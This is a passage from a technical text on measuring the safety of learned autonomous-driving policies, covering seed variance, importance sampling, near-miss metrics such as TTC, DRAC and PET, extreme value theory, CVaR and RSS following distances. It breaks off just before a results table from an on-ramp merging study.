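In reinforcement learning, the network starts with random weights and trains in random traffic, so the same code can produce a good driver in one training run and a poor one in the next. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the training with different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator.

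In *DriveVLM-RL*, the main method averaged 0.20 collisions per episode over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Each run was tested on ten routes, and those figures are consistent with zero, one and five collisions in the three runs. Someone who had trained the policy only once might have reported no collisions or a collision on half the routes.

More test episodes cannot remove this kind of variation. For k training runs with m test episodes each, the uncertainty in the average collision rate is roughly

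standard error = √[s²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)]

where s is the standard deviation of the true rates between runs. Suppose the average rate is 1% and s is 0.5 percentage points. Testing one run for 5,000 episodes gives a standard error of 0.52 points. Testing five runs for 1,000 episodes each gives 0.26 points, with the same amount of simulated driving.

Showing that one training method is better than another requires several training runs of each. To find out whether a single finished policy is safe, it is enough to test that policy. But if the developers trained ten policies and chose the one with the fewest collisions, its low count is probably partly luck, so it needs a new test on different scenarios.

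A bootstrap interval can include variation between training runs and between scenarios. A program draws training runs at random, allowing repeats, then draws scenarios in the same way and calculates the difference between the two methods. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If both methods faced the same scenarios, each draw must use the same scenarios for both methods.

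The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. Three runs allow only ten distinct resamples, while five allow 126. The bootstrap also fails when there are no collisions, because every resample then gives zero. The 3/n rule is better in that case.

### How many real miles

On real roads, the same arithmetic leads to enormous distances. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle's rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

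n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. More precise questions need far more driving:

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test with no such events | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
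| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than this, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 would need about five months. Larger fleets have therefore made the smallest of these targets easier to reach, but the vehicles would already be on public roads while they collected the evidence, and a major software change would put their safety in question again. Simulated runs can reduce the real driving needed if the simulator predicts road results well.

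### Sampling danger more often

Most of those miles would be uneventful. In simulation, a tester can make dangerous situations more common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling, and its formula is

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum of [cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the i-th test episode and cᵢ is 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if not. The probability of that episode is p(xᵢ) in normal traffic and q(xᵢ) in the altered test. The ratio p/q is the weight of the episode.

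Suppose the driver behind speeds up to close the gap in one merge out of 1,000. The policy crashes in 20% of these merges and never in the others, so its true crash rate is 0.02%. A normal test of 1,000 merges would probably contain no crashes. If the tester instead makes the driver close the gap in half of the 1,000 merges, about 100 merges end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, which is 0.02%. Normal testing would need about 550,000 merges to be equally precise.

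Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this idea to whole streams of traffic by making a few dangerous changes to otherwise natural driving. In the version Liu and colleagues describe in Part I, a program multiplies the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash, and adds up the results for each nearby vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes more likely to make its dangerous moves, and the rest drive normally. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights at every step. If the program makes three moves ten times as likely as normal, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

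Such an adversary is hard to train because almost nothing in ordinary traffic helps it learn when to act. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others published a solution, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature* in 2023. It cuts the uncritical moments out of each training episode and joins the critical ones together (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The reward for causing a crash then reaches the decisions that led to it without passing through long stretches of uneventful driving.

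The *Nature* team tested real automated vehicles among virtual traffic on an urban and a motorway test track in Michigan. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method reduced the miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues used this kind of accelerated traffic to test Autoware over about 3,500 laps of the simulated track. They estimated a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The test gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so faulty sensors could not have caused the crashes. A crash rate this high hardly requires accelerated testing, since ordinary simulation could measure it to within 20% in about 32,000 miles. The same precision would take about 32 million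 miles for a system as safe as a human driver.

Other researchers use similar methods mainly to find failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found rare failures that ordinary random testing of a commercial self-driving lorry system had missed. A list of failures helps developers, but testers can't calculate a crash rate from it unless they also know how likely each failure is in normal traffic.

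### When the traffic model is wrong

Reweighting corrects for the tester's changes to the traffic model, but not for errors in the model itself. Suppose the model assumes drivers close the gap in one merge out of 1,000, but real drivers do so in one out of 200. The policy's true crash rate is then 0.1%, but the test will still estimate 0.02%. Running more episodes only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. If the model leaves out a behaviour, such as a driver changing lanes into the same gap, the estimate will not include crashes of that kind.

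Liu and colleagues tried to make their traffic realistic by giving every simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjusted these errors until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is encouraging but to be expected, since the model was tuned to crash statistics. The crash rate could also be right even if simulated drivers react unrealistically to a car that merges in front of them.

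The program uses a stand-in model of the vehicle to predict which moves will endanger the policy before testing it. Yang and colleagues point out that if the policy has weaknesses the stand-in lacks, the test will rarely include the moves that expose them and may underestimate the crash rate. They used several stand-ins and adjusted the mixture as results came in, which made testing more efficient in simulated overtaking.

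*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous for the vehicle, without using traffic probabilities. This method needs no accurate traffic model, but its result is not a crash rate, because a situation that arises every day counts no more than one that arises once in a decade.

A tester who wants a crash rate can recalculate the weights under several plausible traffic models. In the merge example, if drivers close the gap in between one in 2,000 and one in 200 merges, the estimated crash rate ranges from 0.01% to 0.1%. The tester can use the same 1,000 episodes for the whole range because only the weights change.

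## Measuring near misses

Counting collisions is an inefficient way to compare two policies that both crash very rarely. If one crashes in 1 merge out of 10,000 and the other in 1 out of 20,000, a tester needs about 470,000 merges per policy to detect the difference reliably. If the same policies have near misses in 2% and 1% of merges, about 2,300 merges per policy are enough. Road-safety engineers measure near misses for the same reason. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes the safety pyramid they usually use, with rare crashes at the top and more common near misses below. Near misses are a useful substitute only if they rise and fall with crashes, and the evidence for that is mixed.

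Engineers calculate surrogate safety measures from vehicles' positions and speeds. Four measures cover most situations at merges and crossings: time to collision, time headway, required deceleration and post-encroachment time.

### One merge

Suppose the ego vehicle enters the main road with a bumper-to-bumper gap of 15 m to the car behind. The ego vehicle is travelling at 18 m/s and the car behind at 25 m/s, so the gap is closing at 7 m/s.

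time to collision (TTC) = gap / closing speed = 15/7 = 2.1 s

time headway = gap / follower's speed = 15/25 = 0.6 s

required deceleration (DRAC) = closing speed² / (2 × gap) = 49/30 = 1.6 m/s²

Time to collision (TTC) assumes that both cars keep their speed and direction. Headway is the time the follower needs to cover the current gap, whatever the car in front does next. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking rate that just avoids contact. It also roughly measures how much the merging car relies on the follower's courtesy.

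A DRAC of 1.6 m/s² is gentle braking, but the formula assumes the follower brakes immediately. If the driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 8 m and the required braking rises to 3.1 m/s². A 1.5-second delay raises it to 5.4 m/s². The ego vehicle's acceleration also affects the result. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² as it joins, TTC rises to 2.6 s and the follower needs to brake at only 0.6 m/s². A tester therefore has to state whether the calculation includes acceleration.

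Now set both speeds to 18 m/s and shrink the gap to 3 m. The cars are no longer closing, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero. Headway is 0.17 s. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 4 m/s², and the follower takes one second to react and brakes equally hard, they collide 1.25 seconds after the ego vehicle started braking. Someone who used only TTC would record this merge as perfectly safe. (The RSS minimum distance, which allows for reaction time and hard braking ahead, would also flag it.)

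### When paths cross

At a crossing the two cars are not following each other, so headway means little. Post-encroachment time (PET) fits better:

PET = time the second vehicle enters the conflict area − time the first vehicle leaves it

Suppose the ego vehicle crosses a main road and its rear bumper leaves the conflict area 6.2 seconds into the episode. A car on the main road enters the area at 7.1 seconds, so PET is 0.9 s. If that car was travelling at a constant 14 m/s (50 km/h), it was 12.6 m from the area when the ego vehicle left it.

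Post-encroachment time (PET) requires no prediction, only the outline of the conflict area and accurate times. But testers can calculate it only after both vehicles have passed, and it doesn't show how the gap came about. A PET of 0.9 s could occur because the main-road driver held a steady speed. It could also occur because the driver would have arrived just as the ego vehicle left, but braked at 4 m/s² for the last 2.5 seconds. A related measure, time advantage, is the PET predicted at a given moment if both vehicles hold their speed. In the second case, it would have been about zero before the braking.

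TTC needs a two-dimensional version when paths cross at an angle. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used one that treats each vehicle as a rectangle. The program draws a line from every corner of one rectangle in the direction of the relative velocity, which is the first vehicle's velocity minus the second's. It measures how far each line runs before it meets the other rectangle, then does the same from the other vehicle's corners, with the direction reversed. Then

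two-dimensional TTC = shortest distance / relative speed

If no line meets the other rectangle, TTC is infinite.

Time to collision (TTC) can depend on whether the program treats vehicles as points or as rectangles. For example, the ego vehicle is crossing at 5 m/s, and its centre is 5 m short of the point where the paths cross. Another car approaches from the side at 14 m/s with its centre 20 m short. Both are 5 m long and 2 m wide. If the program treats them as points, they reach the crossing 0.43 s apart and TTC is infinite. If it treats them as rectangles, they touch after 1.18 s.

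This measure can also change suddenly. At 7.1 m/s the ego vehicle would still be hit after 1.18 s, but at 7.3 m/s it would just get clear, and TTC would be infinite. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, found such a jump in a recorded merge at an intersection. Two-dimensional TTC fell to its lowest value, 1.64 s, when the cars needed a relative acceleration of only 0.07 m/s² to avoid each other. It then jumped to infinity. A tester using only TTC would have judged the danger greatest when the conflict was almost over.

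| Measure | Data needed | At a merge | At a crossing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Outlines and velocities of both vehicles | Suits a faster follower | Needs the two-dimensional version | Infinite at equal speeds, however small the gap |
| Headway | Gap and follower's speed | Suits tight gaps | Rarely useful | Ignores closing speed |
| DRAC | Gap and closing speed | Suits a follower who has to brake | Useful if one vehicle must brake for the other | Leaves out reaction time |
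| PET | Times of entering and leaving the conflict area | Possible, but headway is simpler | Suits vehicles that pass one after the other | Hides any braking that created the gap |

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, reviewed 43 measures and proposed choosing among them by listing the test's requirements, ranking them, and discarding the measures that fail each one in turn. They tried this on a car turning left across oncoming traffic. They discarded TTC because a simple prediction that treats vehicles as points seldom produces a collision at an intersection, and headway because it is a measure for car-following. They kept PET and required braking. The method is sensible, but as the researchers acknowledge, many of the ratings it depends on, including those for validity, are their own expert judgments.

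### Choices that change the count

Return to the merge at 18 and 25 m/s, and suppose the follower reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². TTC is 2.1 s at first and falls to 0.97 s before the braking takes effect. By the time the speeds match, 1.9 m is left between the cars. Whether this is a near miss, and how bad a one, depends on the rule:

| Threshold | Near miss at the moment of entry? | Near miss by lowest TTC? | Time spent below threshold |
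|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Yes | Yes | 2.6 s |
| 1.5 s | No | Yes | 1.8 s |
| 1 s | No | Yes | 0.5 s |

Researchers have not settled on a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold for near misses. Liu, Prato and Markkula mapped conflicts with a TTC of up to 1.5 s, a common choice, while BehaviorBench uses 3 s to select its scenes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that many events below 1.5 s end safely and that there is no consensus on where danger begins unless TTC is very low. Moving the threshold from 3 s to 1 s can change which of two policies ranks higher, so a tester should publish the whole TTC distribution, or at least the counts at several thresholds fixed before the test.

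The lowest value in an episode may come from a single bad frame of data. Time spent below the threshold is steadier, but a policy can accumulate more of it just because its episodes last longer. Westhofen and colleagues describe a measure that adds up how far TTC falls below the threshold at each moment, so half a second at a TTC of 0.5 s counts for more than half a second at 1.4 s. They found no general answer to which summary is best.

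The near-miss rate depends on whether it is calculated per merge or per pair of vehicles. If every merge has eight vehicles near the ego vehicle, and 60 of 1,000 merges contain one near miss each, the rate is 6% per merge but 0.75% per pair. The rate per merge, which uses the worst pair in each merge, is easier to compare with a collision rate. It should include pairs that don't involve the ego vehicle, since a late merge may leave the follower unharmed but cause a near miss between the two cars behind it.

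A low sampling rate can leave near misses uncounted. At one sample per second, the lowest TTC recorded in the example would be exactly 1.0 s, so the merge would not count as below 1 s. At two samples per second, a PET of 0.9 s is recorded as either 0.5 s or 1.0 s. Many simulators already produce ten samples per second, which keeps the error in PET below 0.1 s.

Treating cars as points makes a merge look safer. Two 5 m cars with a 15 m gap between them have their centres 20 m apart. Using the distance between centres instead of the gap raises TTC at entry from 2.1 s to 2.9 s and lowers DRAC from 1.6 m/s² to 1.2 m/s².

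### Evidence that near misses predict crashes

A useful measure should indicate more danger before real crashes than in ordinary driving. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, tested this on crashes and near-crashes recorded by equipment in cars during the 100-Car study and the much larger SHRP2 study. For each measure, they considered all alarm settings that caught at least 80% of the dangerous events and calculated how often, on average, the measure gave no alarm during safe driving.

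| Measure | Safe sequences without a false alarm, 100-Car | The same, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 87% | 52% |
| Time advantage | 89% | 62% |
| Emergency index (a measure of the evasive braking needed) | 90% | 57% |
| GSSM (learned) | 88% | 86% |
| Li and colleagues' score (learned) | 98% | 90% |

The simple formulas did about as well as GSSM on the first collection, but on the second they raised false alarms in roughly 40–50% of safe sequences. So these measures carry information about crashes, but a threshold that works in one set of recordings may not work in another.

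*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents GSSM, a network that learns how much room people normally leave in a given situation and gives a high score to unusually tight spacing. Li and colleagues object that unusual driving is not always dangerous and that common behaviour sometimes is. They trained their own score on pairs of moments, which avoids having to put a number on the danger of each one. The training ranks a moment just before a crash above an earlier one, a moment from a dangerous event above one from normal driving, and a scene altered to have a smaller gap or higher closing speed above the original. The 100-Car results rest on only 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences, and Li and colleagues had trained the score on other events from the same study, so the SHRP2 column is the better test.

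Cheng and colleagues propose evasive acceleration, a measure that needs no training. It is the smallest constant change in the two vehicles' relative motion, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. They compared 658 reconstructed crashes with about 44,000 conflicts from ordinary traffic. Evasive acceleration ranked a random moment from the last 1.5 seconds before a crash above the worst moment of a random harmless conflict about 93% of the time. The older measures, including TTC and DRAC, did so between 46% and 87% of the time. The crashes and the harmless conflicts came from different sources, so some of the separation may reflect differences in the recordings.

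Evasive acceleration also has a drawback in dense traffic, because its definition involves only two vehicles. In the merge above, the follower could avoid the ego vehicle by moving 2 m sideways in 2.1 s, which takes about 0.9 m/s², less than the 1.6 m/s² needed for braking. The measure counts this escape even if a lorry occupies the next lane. A tester at a congested merge should therefore report DRAC alongside evasive acceleration.

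### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events rarer than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to driving, it treats a crash as a near miss with a TTC of zero. The tester takes the lowest TTC from each merge, keeps the values below a threshold u, and fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far they fall below it. The chance that one of these near misses is a crash is

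R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes the spread of the values and ξ the shape of the tail. If the expression in brackets is negative, R is zero. The crash rate is R multiplied by the share of merges below the threshold.

If 200 of 10,000 merges have a TTC below 1.5 s, and the fit gives σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, then R = 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, and the estimated crash rate is one in 51,000 merges. The tester can make this estimate even if none of the 10,000 merges ends in a crash.

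The estimate is very sensitive to errors in the fit. With only 200 near misses, σ = 0.35 with ξ = −0.1 and σ = 0.45 with ξ = −0.3 would both be within the normal range of error, but the first fit gives one crash in about 13,000 merges and the second gives a crash probability of zero. The estimate also depends on the threshold. Analysts usually try many thresholds and look for a range in which the fitted shape stays steady, which leaves room for judgment.

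Engineers have used the method on real intersections for two decades. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko's 2006 work with linking PET to right-angle crashes without using crash records to fit the model. Liu, Prato and Markkula tried the method with simulated traffic, which is closer to what a policy tester would do. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each of five signalled intersections in Leeds and compared the predictions with police records for 2021–2023.

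When a network trained on recorded traffic drove the cars, the average prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five intersections. That is encouraging, but the intervals were wide. For an intersection with one recorded crash a year, the interval was 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. Pooling the near misses from the five runs and fitting one curve lowered the prediction for that intersection from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, and only three of the five predictions stayed within their intervals.

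The method failed with rule-based traffic. Predictions from both the IDM and Wiedemann car-following models were either zero or statistically invalid, because the models' low TTC values came in separate clumps instead of a smooth tail. The researchers used default settings, and earlier studies that adjusted the Wiedemann model to recordings from the same intersection had more success. A tester who runs a policy in default IDM traffic should still not extrapolate its near misses to a crash rate. Counting the learned model's simulated crashes was no better, predicting 47,304 crashes a year at one intersection that recorded 2.67.

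### Policies that drive unlike people

All of this evidence comes from human driving, and a learned policy can break the link between near misses and crashes in several ways.

When the ego vehicle has to brake, the same time to collision (TTC) is less dangerous for a policy than for a human driver because the policy reacts faster. In the example, a policy that responds in 0.1 s needs to brake at 1.7 m/s², whereas a driver who takes 1.5 s needs 5.4 m/s². When the ego vehicle merges in front of a person, that person has to react, so the human threshold still applies. Testers should count these two kinds of near miss separately.

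A policy may also crash without a history of near misses. Extreme value theory works only if behaviour changes smoothly enough for ordinary near misses to indicate what the rare cases look like. A human driver who often leaves too little room will occasionally leave none, but a learned policy may fail only from one particular starting position, as Schester and Ortiz's did on their longest ramp. Such a policy could leave generous gaps in nearly every merge and still hit a car in the remaining few.

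Learned measures also depend on the data used to train them. GSSM learns normal spacing from human driving, so it may give a bad score to a policy with unusual but safe habits. A danger score learned in simulation may mostly reflect the simulator. When Li and colleagues trained their score only on simulated conflicts between IDM vehicles, it reached just 20% on a stricter version of their test on real driving, against 97% for the score trained on real events.

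*PRISMA* (2023) estimates the risk in a situation by simulating many ways it could continue. Testers can replace the human driver model in those simulations with a model of the automated driver. This makes the risk estimate specific to that driver, but its accuracy depends on how accurate the model is.

Testers can also check directly how closely near misses track crashes, by taking several saved versions of a policy, using accelerated testing to produce enough crashes for each, and dividing crashes by near misses. If the ratio is about the same for every version, near misses are a fair way to compare them. A version with half as many near misses could easily be more dangerous if the ratio varies tenfold. *Simulating the Unseen* describes near-miss measures in general as reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

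### Training on the test measure

Time to collision (TTC) appears in many reward functions, often as the closeness term, and Cheng and colleagues note that the nuPlan and NAVSIM benchmarks also use it for scoring. A policy can therefore be trained and evaluated on the same quantity. In *Optimizing Roundabout Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning with Safety and Comfort Constraints*, Nadar and Härri trained a policy to enter a roundabout in CARLA. The policy receives a predicted TTC as an input, and its reward depends on the difference between its own TTC and that of the nearest approaching car. They report that reward rose and that speed and jerk stayed mostly within limits, but they don't report a collision rate. Good TTC values from this policy would show that the training had worked, but would be weak evidence of safety.

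Penalizing low time-to-collision (TTC) during training could teach a policy to merge too close to other cars. A policy that loses reward whenever TTC is below 3 s can avoid the penalty by leaving more room, but it can also do so by matching the traffic's speed and merging 3 m ahead of another car, because TTC stays high when the two cars travel at equal speeds.

To find out which of these a policy has learned, the tester can train a second version without the TTC term and run both in the same scenarios. The comparison should use headway, DRAC, PET and collisions, provided none of them was in the reward. PET is convenient here because designers can't readily use it as a step-by-step reward. *Towards Safe and Sustainable Autonomous Vehicles Using Environmentally-Friendly Criticality Metrics* (2022) explains that its value is unknown until both vehicles have passed. The paper also warns that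 rewarding a high PET could teach a car to drive slowly, so PET results should be reported with the time each crossing took.

The tester should then simulate sudden braking after each completed merge. Just after the ego vehicle joins, the simulator overrides the policy and brakes the vehicle at 4 m/s² to a stop. The follower brakes at the same rate after a one-second delay, because an ordinary IDM follower would react instantly and hide the problem. If both vehicles are travelling at 18 m/s, a follower 20 m behind stops with 2 m to spare and one 3 m behind crashes, although TTC was infinite in both merges before the braking began. If the version trained on TTC has better TTC values but crashes just as often in this test, training has improved the measure without making the driving safer. Another sign of this is a cluster of merges whose lowest TTC is, for example, 3.1 s, just above the penalty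 threshold.

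## Measuring severe and worst-case risk

Suppose a tester records how hard the following driver has to brake in each merge. The driver always has to brake at 1 m/s² with policy A, but with policy B has to brake at 0.5 m/s² in 95% of merges and 10.5 m/s² in the other 5%. Both policies average 1 m/s², but an ordinary car's tyres cannot deliver 10.5 m/s², so in one merge out of 20, policy B leaves the following driver unable to avoid a collision by braking.

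A percentile can also mislead. Policy B's 95th percentile is 0.5 m/s², half of policy A's, because all of its bad merges lie just beyond that point.

### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. Over the worst 5% of merges, it is 1 m/s² for policy A and 10.5 m/s² for policy B. To estimate it, the tester sorts the episodes from worst to best and averages the top of the list:

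CVaR = sum of the k largest losses / k, where k = α × n

Here n is the number of episodes and α is the share of worst episodes to average. With 1,000 merges and a share of 5%, the tester averages the worst 50. Episodes from accelerated testing have unequal weights, so the tester works down from the worst episode until the weights add up to 5% of the total, then takes a weighted average.

The result depends on the mix of scenarios. If half the test consists of merges onto an empty road, policy B's bad merges make up only 2.5% of the total, and its CVaR falls to 5.5 m/s². Testers should therefore calculate CVaR separately for each road layout and traffic density. They also need to decide how to score collisions, because required deceleration becomes infinite if the cars are still closing when they touch. One option is to cap the loss at a stated value, such as 12 m/s².

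CVaR needs more episodes than an average does, since most of the data play no part in it. In a test of 100 merges, it is the average of just five. About a quarter of such tests would contain three or fewer of policy B's bad merges, giving an estimate of 6.5 m/s² or less instead of 10.5. For larger tests, the uncertainty is roughly

standard error = √{[s² + (1 − α)(CVaR − q)²] / (αn)}

where q is the loss at the edge of the worst share and s is the standard deviation within that share. Suppose the worst 5% of merges begin at 4 m/s² and average 6 m/s², with a standard deviation of 2. A test of 1,000 merges then measures CVaR to within about 0.8 m/s² at 95% confidence. Getting within 0.3 m/s² takes about 6,700 merges. For the worst 1%, the same precision takes about 34,000 if the tail is exponential.

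### How severe a collision is

A collision count treats a scraped bumper the same as a crash into a car's door. Most simulators already have the data needed to tell them apart, which are each vehicle's speed, direction and mass. The tester should save these values from the last time step before the collision, because the simulator may change the speeds on impact.

Impact speed is the relative speed at contact. Injuries depend more directly on how much each vehicle's velocity changes, which engineers call delta-v. If the two vehicles stay together after the impact, then

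delta-v of vehicle 1 = relative speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. When a 1,500 kg car and a 15,000 kg lorry meet at a relative speed of 5 m/s, the car's velocity changes by 4.5 m/s and the lorry's by only 0.5 m/s. The formula overstates the change in a glancing collision, in which the vehicles slide past each other.

An injury-risk curve, which researchers fit to crash records, converts delta-v into a probability of serious injury. It often has the form

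risk = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b × delta-v))

The table compares two collisions between cars of equal mass, using a = 7 and b = 0.6 purely as an illustration.

| | Scrape at a merge | Side impact at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at contact | 20 and 18 m/s, same direction | 14 and 5 m/s, at right angles |
| Relative speed | 2 m/s | 14.9 m/s |
| Delta-v | 1 m/s | 7.4 m/s |
| Risk of serious injury | 0.17% | 7.3% |

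On this curve, one side impact is as dangerous as 44 scrapes. The real difference is probably larger, because a door protects people less than a bonnet does. A proper analysis would use separate curves for side impacts, pedestrians and cyclists.

The tester can calculate the average injury risk per episode by adding up the risk over all collisions and dividing by the number of episodes. Taking the CVaR of this risk over the worst 5% of episodes often adds no information. If a policy collides in 0.5% of episodes, the worst 5% includes every collision, and the CVaR is 20 times the average. To learn about the most severe collisions, the tester has to use a share of episodes smaller than the collision rate, such as the worst 0.1%, or average the injury risk over the worst tenth of collisions.

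### The RSS following distance

A tester can also look for severe risk without simulating an emergency stop after each merge by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which gives the minimum distance at which the follower could still stop in time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, proposed RSS.

The worst case for a follower starts when the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes a reaction time ρ to respond and may even be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. With follower speed v and front speed u, the safe distance is

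d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. In the merge from the previous section, the follower travels at 25 m/s and the ego vehicle at 18 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the ego vehicle, the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Travelled at the original speed during the reaction time | 12.5 m |
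| ½aρ² | Added by accelerating during that time | 0.25 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Needed to stop from the new speed, 26 m/s | 84.5 m |
| u²/(2B) | Covered by the ego vehicle while it stops (subtracted) | 20.25 m |
| **d** | **Safe distance** | **77 m** |

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead. After their speeds match, the car ahead is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

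Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove that a follower who starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe, will never hit the car ahead as long as that car brakes no harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) is a formal verification study of the same rule and the rule for cars driving towards each other. The original proof does not cover a follower who has just lost the safe distance because another car cut in. RSS has a separate rule against reckless cut-ins, so under RSS the merging car can be responsible for a rear-end collision that some benchmarks would count against the follower.

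The actual gap in this merge was 15 m, a fifth of the RSS distance, yet the follower needed to brake at only 1.6 m/s². The two measures differ because required deceleration assumes that the ego vehicle continues at 18 m/s, so the follower only has to lose 7 m/s, whereas RSS assumes that the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill. In that case the ego vehicle would stop after 20 m, leaving the follower 35 m in which to stop from 25 m/s. Even without accelerating, the follower would travel 12.5 m before reacting and would then need to brake at nearly 14 m/s², so an emergency stop by the ego vehicle would have caused a crash.

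The 77 m distance also depends heavily on the parameters. If the follower can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the distance falls to 35 m. An RSS result therefore means little unless the tester publishes all four parameters.

### RSS in congested traffic

With the parameters above, RSS requires 34 m between two cars travelling at 18 m/s. The desired gap in IDM with textbook parameters is only 20 m at that speed, so ordinary simulated traffic would violate RSS almost all the time. A tester should therefore count only the violations that the ego vehicle creates or makes worse, and compare their rate with the rate among the other vehicles.

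A policy that had to obey these distances strictly might never merge. In the dense CARLA traffic described earlier, cars moved at 6.6 m/s with an average gap of 13 m. RSS requires 8 m both ahead and behind at that speed, so a 5 m car needs a 21 m gap. Even if every car could brake at 8 m/s², the merge would need a gap of nearly 14 m. These figures assume that the follower reacts in half a second. For a person who takes 1.5 seconds, the distance behind the ego vehicle alone would be 21 m.

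Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They allow a careful car to enter a gap even if others have to adjust, because a car that never did so would block traffic. They acknowledge that the parameters trade safety for usefulness. If B were infinite, for example, a follower would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were stationary. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human drivers, automated vehicles and wet or icy roads. Adjustable values make the rule more practical, but a regulator who shortens the distances to keep traffic moving also accepts that some emergency stops will end in a crash.

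Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, extended RSS to driver assistance with braking that starts earlier and builds up gradually. This makes false alarms less dangerous and is less likely to surprise the driver behind. It does not shorten the distance the car needs in a queue, though. If braking builds up at 2 m/s³, their formula gives a safe distance of 82 m for the merge above and 8.7 m in the dense traffic, slightly more than the original rule.

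A third response is to let the vehicles agree on who goes first. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that lane changes succeeded noticeably more often with negotiation than under RSS and remained safe. Negotiation could help most where RSS is most restrictive, but the other driver or vehicle has to take part.

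### Limiting risk during training

Designers can also try to control risk while the policy is learning. Some put it in the reward, as Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, does with a penalty that grows near vehicles and lane edges. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps risk out of the reward and gives it a separate score, called the cost. The policy must maximise its return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. In a common method, training maximises

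return − λ × (cost − limit)

and raises λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. The designer chooses an acceptable level of cost, and training finds the weight needed to reach it.

The limit usually applies to the average cost, which has the same weakness as any other average. If the cost were the follower's braking and the limit were 1 m/s², policies A and B would both pass, but a constraint on CVaR would reject policy B.

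Many designers add a safety filter, or shield, that replaces actions that look dangerous, as in Tabrizian and colleagues' merge study. A low collision rate may then result more from the filter than from the policy.

### A shield at a dense on-ramp

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined a cost constraint with a shield in highway-env. The ego vehicle had a 70 m zone in which to merge into IDM traffic with starting speeds of 17–27 m/s. The cost covered collisions, predicted dangers and unnecessary decisions, and its limit depended on traffic density and how much risk the passenger would accept. The shield predicted the car's path under each chosen manoeuvre and, if it was dangerous, usually made the car slow down instead.

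The researchers trained each version with five random seeds in medium traffic, then tested it for 400 episodes at each density:

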